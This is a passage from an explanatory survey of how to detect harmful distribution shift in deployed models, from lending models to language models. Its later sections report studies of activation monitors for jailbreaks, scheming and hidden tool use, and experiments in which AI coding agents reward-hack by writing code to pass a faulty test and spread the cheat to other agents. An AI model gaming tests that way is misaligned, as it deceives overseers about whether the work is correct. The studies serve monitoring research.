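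More disagreement doesn't imply more error. Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which it would, but the condition can't be met. It requires disagreement to rise by at least twice an upper limit on the share of inputs that moved, and disagreement between two fixed models can't rise by more than the share that moved. Their guarantee against false alarms defines a harmless shift as one that doesn't increase disagreement, so it doesn't cover a shift that raises disagreement while the model stays accurate.

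*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a harmless shift. The data move into a new region, where a perfectly accurate classifier is still right about every case. Detectron would raise a false alarm because another classifier can agree with the first on the old data and disagree with it in the new region. For the lender, the new region would be a group of high earners whom the model happens to judge correctly.

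### Predicting where the model goes wrong

Amoukou and colleagues at J.P. Morgan train a second model to predict the first one's errors. This can be easier than the original task when the first model does well overall but poorly on certain groups, because the second model only has to recognise those groups.

Amoukou and colleagues use the second model only to separate large errors from small ones, because its predicted errors are usually too inaccurate to simply average and track over time. They use old labelled data to find a pair of cut-offs, one for the true error and one for the predicted error. They choose the pair that catches the most large errors while keeping fewer than 20% of the flagged cases false.

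Suppose 12% of old cases have large errors. The second model flags 10% of all old cases, 8.5% with large errors and 1.5% without. After launch, it flags 16%. If false flags still make up at most 1.5% of all cases, at least 14.5% of current cases have large errors. One version of the test compares this figure with the original 12%, and a more sensitive version uses the 8.5% that the second model correctly flagged before. Both subtract margins of error that remain valid under continuous checking, as in the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas that uses labels.

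The method assumes that false flags do not become more common. If the additional 6% were all cases that look difficult but the model gets right, the alarm would be false. In experiments by Amoukou and colleagues, the assumption held only about half the time, but when it failed, false flags usually rose by less than one percentage point. The method also fails under concept shift, because the second model receives only the inputs.

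The researchers tested the sensitive version on about 7,300 artificial shifts in four tabular datasets. It caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors caught 67%, with 41% of alarms false. The artificial shifts brought back kinds of cases that the researchers had mostly removed from the first model's training data. In an experiment on celebrity photos, the shift increased the share of blond men, a group on which the classifier was already known to do badly. These conditions favour the method, since a second model can learn to recognise cases the first is known to handle badly much more easily than it can recognise a new weakness.

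Amoukou and colleagues ran a harder test on US census data. They trained an income classifier on each state's 2014 data and applied it to other states and later years. The method caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 2% of its alarms were false. On average, the alarm came about 430 cases after the shift. The researchers counted any increase in error as harmful, so some missed shifts may have been too small to matter.

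On health survey data, with all 8,593 current cases, Detectron caught 98% of harmful shifts and the error predictor caught 74%, but 60% of Detectron's alarms were false, against 4% of the error predictor's. Detectron may have been raising an alarm almost every time. In what seems to be the same set of shifts, 679 of 1,697 were harmful, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would also have been wrong 60% of the time.

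The comparison may be unfair to Detectron, though. Before any shift had occurred, it raised alarms in 66% of runs with 100 cases and 88% of runs with 1,000. A correctly calibrated test would do so in perhaps 5% or 10% of runs, so something in the setup probably didn't suit it. Also, in the main experiments on tabular data, a shift counted as harmful if the researchers' own test raised an alarm when given the true errors, which favours their method.

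### Adapting to a shift before raising an alarm

A monitor can also try to correct for a shift and raise an alarm only if the correction fails. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this with weighted conformal martingales, a form of the betting game described in the previous section.

For each new case, the monitor measures how far the prediction was from the correct answer. It then calculates a p-value, roughly the share of old errors at least as large as this one. If nothing has changed, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler bets that the spread will be uneven. A bet on small p-values multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45 and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. As before, the alarm goes off when the stake gets large enough.

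So far, this test would respond to a harmless change in the mix of cases as well. The weights are meant to prevent that. Once a separate test detects that the inputs have shifted, a classifier learns to tell old inputs from new ones. From its output, the monitor estimates

w(x) = (current share of input x) / (reference share of input x)

and gives each old case that weight. If the shift is a covariate shift and the weights are accurate, the p-values spread evenly again and the stake stops growing.

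The separate test and the weights need no labels because they use only inputs, but the monitor can't calculate a p-value for a case until it has that case's label. A lender whose labels take a year to arrive could learn quickly that its applicants had changed, but would wait a year for evidence of harm.

When the labels arrive, the two tests together suggest a cause. If only the main test raises an alarm, the likely cause is a concept shift. If both do, Prinster and colleagues diagnose a covariate shift too extreme to correct for. That rule fails when both kinds of shift occur together. For example, a recession could change who applies for loans and also make each type of applicant riskier. This would look like an extreme covariate shift, and the lender might collect more data on the new applicants without noticing that the familiar types had become riskier too.

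In a test on US medical spending data, the mix of people changed without making the model's prediction intervals less reliable. The unweighted test raised an unnecessary alarm, but the weighted test didn't. The weighted test detected harmful concept shifts on three datasets after an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method under the same limit on false alarms. Under a looser limit, which allows an average of one false alarm per 20,000 cases, the weighted test's advantage was much smaller and disappeared on one dataset.

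Podkopaev and Ramdas compare the loss with a tolerance, whereas WATCH tests whether errors still follow the pattern expected under a correctable covariate shift. WATCH also treats unusually large p-values, which come from unusually small errors, as evidence of a change, so it could raise an alarm when the model becomes more accurate.

### Replaying a shift on old data

Leest and colleagues estimate a model's current error by recreating the observed shift in old labeled data. To do this correctly, a team has to know what caused the shift. In their example, a music streaming service uses a model to predict which subscribers will leave, and recorded listening activity drops. Either people are listening less and are more likely to leave, or a failed database join has replaced some activity counts with zeros while listeners behave as before.

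Each explanation calls for a different calculation. If the population has changed, the team can give more weight to old subscribers with low activity. If the join has failed, it should set the activity of some old subscribers to zero and leave their labels alone. Leest and colleagues tested how much a wrong choice distorts the estimated F1 score. Reweighting was off by 0.01 when behaviour had changed but by 0.16 when the join had failed. Optimal transport, which matches current cases to old ones and uses their labels, was off by 0.41 when behaviour had changed and by 0.05 when the join had failed. When both changes occurred, each method did worse than assuming that the score had stayed the same.

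Their solution combines the two calculations:

1. Record how the pipeline produced each value, for example whether a join succeeded or how old a stored table was.
2. Reproduce the current faults in the old labelled data, including the values the pipeline fills in for missing ones.
3. Reweight the old cases to match the current population, using only variables that the faults didn't affect.
4. Run the model on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the known labels.

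The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy when the researchers removed data. The benchmark contains 12 tabular datasets.

| Average error, in percentage points | Benchmark | Subscribers | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy hasn't changed | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Reweight only | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Reproduce faults and reweight | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The combined method was best here and in most other comparisons. One exception was when loan data went missing, where assuming no change gave a better estimate of F1. An average error of 3 points is also large for a team with a tolerance of 2 points.

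A team can estimate how much repairing a fault would help by repeating the calculation with that fault repaired. In a 12-week simulation of the streaming service, the profile join failed for many subscribers in week 6, but fixing it would barely have improved F1. An altered payment code mattered more. In week 12, repairing an outdated activity table would have lowered F1. The size of a data fault is therefore a poor guide to its harm, and so is the size of a shift as measured by PSI.

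The method failed in week 8 of the same simulation, when performance dropped sharply and the estimate did not show it. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled in a week, for reasons Leest and colleagues couldn't establish, and neither the reproduced faults nor the reweighting accounted for this. The real labels came 37 days later. Leest and colleagues also assumed in their main experiments that the team had identified every fault correctly. When they allowed some of four simultaneous faults to go unnoticed, the estimates became less accurate with each missed fault.

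### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The model's probabilities, and old labels to check them | Each confidence level keeps its accuracy | A recession that makes the same applicants riskier |
| Disagreement (Detectron, D3M) | Training data and fine-tuning for Detectron; a special last layer and held-out data for D3M | The correct answers haven't changed, and more disagreement means more error | New cases that the model happens to get right (false alarm); concept shift (missed) |
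| Error prediction (Amoukou and colleagues) | Old labelled data that include the model's weak spots | False flags don't become more common | Cases that look difficult but aren't (false alarm); concept shift (missed) |
| WATCH (Prinster and colleagues) | Old labels, and a label for each new case | Reweighting can correct for a harmless shift | Late labels; covariate and concept shift together (wrong diagnosis) |
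| Replay (Leest and colleagues) | Old labels and detailed pipeline records | The records show the faults, and unaffected variables capture the change in population | An unexplained surge in cancellations |

No method in the table can detect pure concept shift without new labels. A lender worried mainly about recessions, for example, would gain little from replacing PSI with D3M, since both depend only on the inputs and the model.

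The methods also differ in whether a team can set a tolerance for harm. Confidence and replay estimate the error rate, so a team can compare the result with a limit of 2 extra mistakes per hundred. The test by Amoukou and colleagues lets a team set a tolerance for the share of large errors. D3M's threshold is a percentile of past disagreement, which measures how unusual a batch is but doesn't correspond to any number of extra mistakes.

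None of the papers on D3M, error prediction, WATCH and replay reports a live trial or compares its method with separate checks on each raw input variable. Their experiments use stored data, often with artificial shifts or faults. Leest and colleagues say that trials in production are still needed to find out whether real pipelines keep good enough records and how much work the method takes to maintain. A team could make a first comparison by running one of these methods and its PSI dashboard on past months that now have labels, then counting how many harmful and how many harmless months each one flagged.

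## Do learned representations reveal harmful shift better than raw inputs?

Checking inputs one at a time makes some sense for a loan application, because income and the number of credit enquiries each mean something alone, but a single pixel means very little. A colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and if a new camera angle moves every object slightly to the left, the distribution of brightness at most pixels hardly changes. Testing each number separately also means that the Bonferroni correction allows each test an error rate of only about 1.6 in 100,000. In text, the word "kill" occurs in questions about murder and in questions about stopping a computer program, and its frequency alone doesn't reveal which kind has become more common. Most tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) are also rare, which leaves little data for testing each one.

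The alternative is to convert each image or text into a shorter list of numbers that summarises the whole, and to compare those lists. This can't create evidence of drift that the full inputs lack. If p and q are the new and old distributions of inputs, and φ(p) and φ(q) are the resulting distributions of the representation, then

D(φ(p)‖φ(q)) ≤ D(p‖q)

PSI is the sum of two such divergences, so the same limit applies to it. Inputs with the same representation are counted as one, just as they are when an analyst merges bins, which makes PSI fall. A good representation concentrates a shift in a few numbers, where a test can find it with limited data, but it may discard the part of the shift that does harm.

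### Four ways to test a representation

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared the main methods on small images of digits and everyday objects.

Black-box shift detection tests the deployed model's own outputs, much as lenders used PSI on credit scores. For a classifier with ten classes, it works as follows:

1. Run the old and new images through the model, which gives ten probabilities per image.
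2. Compare the old and new distributions of each probability with a KS test.
3. Raise an alarm if the smallest of the ten p-values is below 0.05/10.

A cruder version counts only which class the model picks and applies a chi-square test. Lipton and colleagues had justified this method for label shift. Suppose a model flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If a share π of patients is ill, the model flags 0.1 + 0.8π of all patients, so any change in π changes the share it flags. The argument fails only if the model flags ill and healthy patients equally often. Rabanser and colleagues found that the method also worked for many other kinds of shift.

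An autoencoder has two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, here 32 numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training makes the rebuilt image as close as possible to the original. To detect drift, a team discards the decoder and compares the codes of old and new images. Because training uses no labels, the codes reflect what the images look like and have no particular connection to the model's task.

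MMD compares whole codes or embeddings instead of one coordinate at a time. A function k gives a similarity of 1 to identical points and close to 0 to distant ones, and then

MMD² = (average k among old points) + (average k among new points) − 2 × (average k between old and new)

If these averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.50, MMD² is 0.22. If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to zero. To find out how large MMD can get by chance, the software pools the samples, splits them at random many times, and recalculates MMD for each split.

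The fourth method, which Singh calls adversarial validation, trains a new classifier to tell old cases from new ones. The classifier learns from half of each sample and is tested on the other half. If nothing has changed, it should be right about 50% of the time. With 1,000 test cases, 527 correct answers would be significant at the 5% level. Training uses up half the data, but the classifier can show which new cases look least like the old ones.

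The table shows the share of simulated shifts that each method detected. The shifts included added noise, rotated images and missing classes.

| Representation and test | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, KS | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Model outputs, KS | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Model outputs, MMD | 35% | 50% | not run |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
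| Old-versus-new classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Representations helped less than one might expect. With 10,000 images, KS tests on raw pixels still found 72% of the shifts. The best representation depended on the test. With MMD, an autoencoder with random weights did best, while the model's outputs did slightly worse than raw pixels at 1,000 images.

Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD. This result may depend on the shifts they chose. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), each distance tested worked best on a different type of drift. Separate KS tests miss changes that appear only in combinations of coordinates, whether those are raw inputs or learned features.

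### More shift, or more of the shift that matters

The percentages above measure drift detection, so they support the claim that representations reveal more shift, but they don't establish whether representations reveal more of the shift that does harm.

Suppose a hospital's model misses 2% of displaced fractures and 30% of hairline ones. Nine in ten fractures are displaced, so it misses 4.8% overall. The hospital monitors its X-rays with a general-purpose image embedding that mostly reflects the body part and the scanner. In spring the hospital buys a scanner with higher contrast. The embeddings change a lot, but the model still misses 4.8%. In autumn a neighbouring hospital takes over most serious accidents, and hairline fractures rise to 40% of fractures. The model now misses 13.2%, but the embeddings have the same distribution as before because the scanner and the mix of body parts haven't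 changed.

The model's outputs would have been a better choice here, because the model flags 87% of patients with fractures, down from 95%. But outputs can also miss harmful shift. They look normal if a new kind of case leads the model to give wrong answers with its usual confidence and in the usual proportions.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a shift can leave a representation unchanged, though they suspect this is very rare unless an attacker causes it. Their tests also detected harmless shifts. In one experiment, the old photos showed 100 objects from one side and the new photos showed them from the other. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests even detected a harmless shift between the standard training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes leaned slightly differently.

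To judge harm, they propose labelling the new cases that the old-versus-new classifier finds most distinctive and checking the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this required labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the cases. This can warn of errors on unusual cases, but it doesn't estimate the overall error rate. If the model is wrong on 40% of the most distinctive cases and they make up 1% of the total, they contribute 0.4 percentage points to the overall error rate.

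Later comparisons give little support to the second claim. Kore and colleagues used MMD on compressed X-ray images and model outputs, and it raised an alarm while average accuracy held steady. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, black-box shift detection and MMD with a learned kernel both missed most of the batches of new photos on which a classifier performed worse. Their own method, based on disagreement between models, caught most of them.

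### PSI and KS on learned features

A team can also apply the old statistics to new variables. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (Tziouvaras, Bertalanič and colleagues, 2025) did this with Bluetooth signals in a campus park. A model uses the signal strength at 25 nodes to predict which of 23 positions a transmitter is in. The data come from winter and from spring, when leaves weaken the signals.

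Their method, ALERT, trains a small neural network on the old labelled data and records the activations of its upper layers for old and new data. It then calculates the KS p-value and PSI twice, once on the raw data and once on the activations, and combines all four numbers into a score for whether to retrain:

U = ½ × [1 − (p_raw + p_learned)/2 + S((PSI_raw + PSI_learned)/2)]

where S is the sigmoid function, which keeps the PSI part below 1. The table compares ALERT with three tests that use only raw data.

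| Method | Drifted batches caught, of 10 | Unchanged batches flagged, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 9 | 1 |
| Cramér-von Mises test | 8 | 10 |
| Anderson-Darling test | 5 | 9 |
| PSI | 2 | 18 |

The result for raw PSI is suspicious. With ten bins and 16,290 records per batch, PSI would average about 0.001 without drift, so it should almost never cross the usual thresholds. Reversing every PSI verdict would catch 8 drifted batches with 2 false alarms, nearly matching ALERT. The code may have reversed the verdicts, or the "unchanged" batches may have differed in some other way, such as their mix of positions. Either way, the comparison is poor evidence that raw PSI fails here.

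The learned features' contribution is also unclear. Tziouvaras and colleagues report that each of the four numbers made up between 7% and 45% of the score, but they don't report how well the learned features alone detect drift. The location model got worse on every drifted batch and stayed accurate on the others, so the experiment couldn't show whether harmless drift would cause false alarms. On a second dataset of only eight batches, ALERT caught four of the five drifted batches with no false alarms, while raw PSI caught three and raised two false alarms.

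The idea is still reasonable. PSI was first used on credit scores, and a feature that a network has learned for the task resembles a credit score more than a raw signal reading does.

### When the embedding itself changes

Updating the model that computes embeddings can shift them even when the inputs stay the same. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tested how this could affect a safety classifier. They used small Qwen language models to turn 10,000 online comments into embeddings, scaled each embedding to length 1, and trained a logistic regression to recognise toxic comments. Its AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90. They then added random noise to the test embeddings to imitate a model update. When the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.02 per coordinate, AUROC fell to around 0.50, no better than guessing, and the classifier made 72% of its errors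 with more than 80% confidence.

They describe noise of 0.02 as 2% of the embedding's length, or a turn of about 1 degree. It is actually far larger. Each of the 896 coordinates receives its own noise, so the total length of the noise is

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

The noise is 60% as long as the embedding. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. Noise of about 0.0006 per coordinate would turn it by 1 degree. In the paper's results, AUROC falls by less than 5% for any noise below 0.01.

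The noise also differs from a real update because it is independent for every comment, so two nearly identical comments move in different directions. A real update applies the same new weights to both, so they would probably move together. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measured how fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small dataset, changed the average activations of four language models. Although the activations had thousands of dimensions, five directions accounted for at least 97% of the variation between runs. A full upgrade to a new model may cause more varied changes, but there is no reason to expect them to resemble independent noise.

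In another test, Sahoo and colleagues added the same small vector to every embedding and reported a similar collapse, which is hard to explain. This shift changes every comment's score by almost the same amount, so the ranking of comments, and therefore AUROC, should barely change. The shift could make a fixed toxicity cut-off fail, but AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently and that the size of real drift is unknown, so their experiments don't establish that ordinary updates break safety classifiers. Their advice to keep labelled examples and retest the classifier after every update is still sensible. A team that monitors embeddings for drift also needs to recompute the reference embeddings with the new model after each update. Otherwise, the alarm may go off even though users are sending the same messages.

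The failure would also have been easier to detect than they suggest. Average confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.73. In a test set of 2,000 comments, chance would rarely move that average by more than about 0.01, so a KS test on the confidence scores would have caught the change.

### Activations of language models

Researchers use language models' activations to detect unfamiliar inputs. Some of this work evaluates only whether a method detects shift, not whether the shift is harmful. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, defines the task as deciding whether an input comes from the training distribution.

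In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested for shift in the scores of four safety classifiers instead of in activations. KS tests detected 694 of 800 simulated shifts without raising an alarm on a matching unshifted stream. But the reference prompts were harmless and the new ones mostly harmful, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have shifted. Leong notes that the experiment measures a change in scores, not lost accuracy. The false alarm rate was also 5.4 times as high on more varied traffic, unless Leong recalibrated the test for that traffic.

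Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, came closer to testing behaviour. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. Their detectors learned what activations look like on easy questions with the first set of names, then had to pick out the faulty mode on hard questions. For a Mistral model, one standard detector had an AUROC of 0.82 overall, 0.83 on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer and 0.79 where it gave a wrong one. The detector therefore recognised the faulty mode about equally well whether or not the answer was wrong. It could help someone find the faulty rule before it does damage, but it would be a poor way to count errors. Results varied widely by task and model, from almost perfect on arithmetic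 to near chance on several other subjects.

Two studies from 2026 scored activations directly against unsafe behaviour. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, started with a guard model, a classifier that reads conversations and flags unsafe ones. They deliberately left seven kinds of failure out of its training data, including jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), extreme flattery and lying about failed tool calls. They then added a measure of how unusual the guard model's activations were, the Mahalanobis distance:

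distance = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here h is the list of activations for a conversation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations for safe training conversations. The distance measures how far h is from μ relative to the usual variation in that direction. The monitor flags a conversation if the guard's score plus a multiple of this distance crosses a threshold, which Feng and colleagues set so that the monitor flags 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

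| Conversations | Flagged by guard alone | Flagged by guard plus distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average of all seven failures | 31.3% | 38.1% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% |

The distance helped catch unsafe behaviour, but it reacted even more strongly to a harmless change of language. Suppose a service receives 100 unsafe conversations of these seven kinds and 500 harmless ones in Swahili. Adding the distance would catch about seven more of the unsafe conversations but flag 492 of the harmless ones. When Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, it flagged only 7.6% of the rest, with no loss in average detection. Developers can therefore remove this kind of false alarm by adding a few examples, but only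 after someone has noticed it and confirmed that the conversations are harmless.

Almost all the insecure code went undetected, even though it was very different from the training data. Feng and colleagues point out that a model's activations can lose distinctions that didn't matter in training. The hospital's embedding loses distinctions in the same way in the fracture example.

Nghiem and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. For each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, they gave the model prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait and used the difference between the average activations as the trait's direction. During fine-tuning they regularly ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average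 activations had moved along each direction. A regression fitted to earlier runs with known behaviour predicted the rate of misaligned answers from the seven movements. They called a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) dangerous if the measured rate was above 6%.

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along the seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
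| Total distance moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| The seven main directions of change in earlier runs | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 31.8% | 19.9% |

Choosing trait directions related to the harm worked better than measuring general drift, though part of the advantage came from the type of regression. With linear regression, the trait directions missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones.

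In a second experiment, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The dangerous answers led to misalignment rates of 7% to 26%, and the harmless ones to less than 0.5%. Yet in two of the four models, harmless training moved the activations 72% and 65% as far along the trait directions as dangerous training did. An alarm based only on distance could easily fail to distinguish harmless training from dangerous training.

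The monitor gave little early warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm at the checkpoint where misbehaviour crossed the limit, and in the others it was early as often as late. It also depends on labelled examples from similar models. It missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied unadjusted to a larger Qwen model, and still missed 16% after refitting. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that readings from a middle layer changed along with measured behaviour, which supports the general approach.

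A detector trained to recognise errors from activations can perform worse when the data shift. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that such detectors perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), a detector used a coding model's activations to predict whether the model's verdict on a program was correct. Its AUROC was 0.76 on familiar programming languages and 0.67 on new ones. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.64 on the new languages. A variant of the detector using only activations that causally affect the verdict had an AUROC of 0.73 on the new languages, but it had no such advantage on a second model.

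## Can input monitoring detect a change in a language model's behaviour?

A team that uses a language model through another company's service usually can't inspect the model's activations, but it can monitor the prompts. Univariate input monitoring needs variables, which the team has to derive from the prompt text. Common choices are the prompt's length, language and topic, and the user's intent, such as summarising a document or fixing code. Software can measure length directly, and another language model can assign the topic and intent. Each variable then has a distribution over a few categories, so the team can calculate PSI on it as it would for income bands.

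These variables describe a prompt much less completely than income and credit enquiries describe a loan application. "Summarise this contract" and "Summarise this contract but leave out the penalties" have the same language, topic and intent, and almost the same length. If many users switched from the first request to the second, the assistant would produce far more misleading summaries, but PSI would barely change.

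### Describing queries without reading them

Levit, Ledgard and colleagues at Microsoft built a large system of this kind, called PROXYDRIFT. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes its use in a set of office programs with hundreds of millions of users. Privacy rules stop the engineers from reading what users write, so a language model inside the protected system reads each session. It fills in a form with 21 descriptors, and only this form leaves the system. The model judges 17 of the descriptors, including intent, formality, emotion and subject. Software measures the other four, which are the character count, word count, language and types of attached file.

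PROXYDRIFT compares current queries with the test set that Microsoft uses to evaluate its assistant, and not with older queries. For each descriptor, it calculates the Jensen-Shannon distance d, which is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It then shuffles the test set's shares among the categories 50,000 times and takes the average distance, d̄:

alignment = max(0, 1 − d / d̄)

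A weighted average combines the 21 results. Experts choose the weights, and descriptors that overlap count for less. An alignment below one third is "bad", and an alignment of two thirds or more is "good".

These bands have the same weaknesses as Lewis's. They don't account for sample size, because d̄ is computed from reshuffled shares and doesn't measure sampling noise. They can also classify a tiny difference as bad. Suppose 52% of users' queries are formal and 48% informal, while the test set is split evenly. Shuffling two equal shares changes nothing, so d equals d̄ and the alignment is 0, the worst possible score. PSI for the same difference is 0.0016.

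The overall score did point to a real problem with the old test set for Excel tasks, which had an alignment of 0.28. Levit and colleagues generated synthetic queries that copied the mix in real use, and this set scored 0.92. A language model judge rated the Excel assistant's accuracy at 3.71 out of 5 on the new set, compared with 4.29 on the old one. The old tests had therefore probably made the assistant look better than it was. But this is a single comparison, and some of the extra difficulty may come from how the synthetic queries were written.

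The descriptors were weak predictors of user satisfaction. Levit and colleagues examined 5,293 queries that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Only seven of the 21 descriptors consistently helped predict the rating, and the best removed only about 2.5% of the uncertainty about it. Some individual values were more informative. Users gave a thumbs-down after 93% of queries that expressed frustration, and a thumbs-up after 51% of requests for a summary, compared with 27% of all queries. (The paper elsewhere gives this dataset's approval rate as 70.5%, apparently because the rates for two datasets were swapped.) Frustration may also result from earlier bad answers, which would make it a delayed sign of poor quality and not a cause.

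In a second study, Levit and colleagues used ratings to look for faults in Microsoft Copilot's answers to questions about spreadsheets. Questions that depended on filters, formulas, charts or cell styling got more thumbs-down ratings than average, although none of the four differences was significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Following up on these ratings, engineers found that the software dropped some of this information when it converted spreadsheets for the model. After they fixed the conversion, 8 of 20 sampled questions that had received a thumbs-down got a satisfactory answer. Comparing old and new questions might never have revealed this fault, since nothing in the study suggests that the questions had changed.

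PROXYDRIFT shows that a company can track the mix of queries at very large scale without reading them, but not that its alarms indicate worse answers. Levit and colleagues didn't test whether a fall in alignment comes before a fall in quality, and they leave the link between the descriptors and live measures of quality to future work.

### A different mix of requests

Input monitoring is most likely to detect a change in behaviour when the model stays the same and users start asking for different things. Suppose an assistant makes errors in 4% of summaries and 20% of spreadsheet tasks. If spreadsheet tasks grow from 10% to 30% of requests, the overall error rate rises from 5.6% to 8.8%. The PSI on intent is 0.27, which is above Lewis's threshold for action.

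The alarm depends on a category that separates easy requests from hard ones. If users moved from simple spreadsheets to complicated ones, the error rate could rise as much with no change in intent. A rare but dangerous kind of request can also multiply while PSI stays in the stable band, as the claims from the dishonest garage did. The model that assigns the categories may also merge rare ones with others. When Levit and colleagues generated queries from filled-in forms and classified them again, rare emotions such as curiosity and uncertainty often came back as "neutral".

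OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI hadn't seen as much a year earlier. A monitor that tracked the topics of requests could have measured this change. The change matters because a flattering answer about giving up medication may do much more harm than one about a poem. But a topic count can't show whether the answers are flattering.

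### A few words of context

A language model's input includes the user's latest request, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), earlier turns in the conversation and any documents the software retrieves. Agents that work in a team may also read each other's work. A short passage in any of these can affect the model's behaviour more than a large change of topic.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code merely to pass the test, so an honest agent had to accept the failure or report it. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' code, which marked each entry as accepted or rejected. Among these agents, 94% cheated when the record contained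 an accepted cheat, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

The size of the effect depended on the model. In a separate experiment, gpt-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when the record contained no accepted cheat and 86% of the time when it contained one. For gpt-5.6-terra, the rates were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat.

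Even one sentence could have a large effect. When Vaid told agents working alone that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. In another experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but 68% did so when the record noted that an audit had overturned the acceptance.

Vaid didn't test any drift statistic, so the experiments can't show how well one would have worked. The usual descriptors would probably have done badly, because an honest solution and a cheat are both code for the same problem, and one extra sentence barely changes a prompt's length, topic or intent. A team could create a variable for "contains an accepted cheat", but only if it already knew that accepted cheats mattered and could recognise them. Even then, a rise in such contexts from 1% to 5% would give a PSI of 0.07,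 which the fixed bands class as stable.

This counts as covariate shift if the team treats the whole context as the input, because only the mix of contexts has changed and the model responds to each one as it always did. If the team treats only the programming problem as the input, the model's behaviour has changed while the input stayed the same.

Context from earlier in a conversation can also affect a model's behaviour. Vaid showed agents a record containing an accepted cheat, then gave them a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation. They cheated on the second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. A monitor that checked only the second problem and its record would have found no difference between the two groups.

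Agents also take each other's outputs as inputs, so a change can grow quickly. In networks of 256 agents, where Vaid planted one cheater and the honest agents stayed silent, the cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Catching a cheat didn't remove its influence. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat.

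Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results therefore show that a small change in context can have a large effect, but not how often this happens in deployed systems.

### A change in the model or its software

The formula for expected loss in the first section assumed that nobody changes the model. Companies that run language models update them often, and also change the software around them. If users keep sending the same requests after such a change, every statistic calculated from those requests stays the same, so no threshold on those statistics will detect the change.

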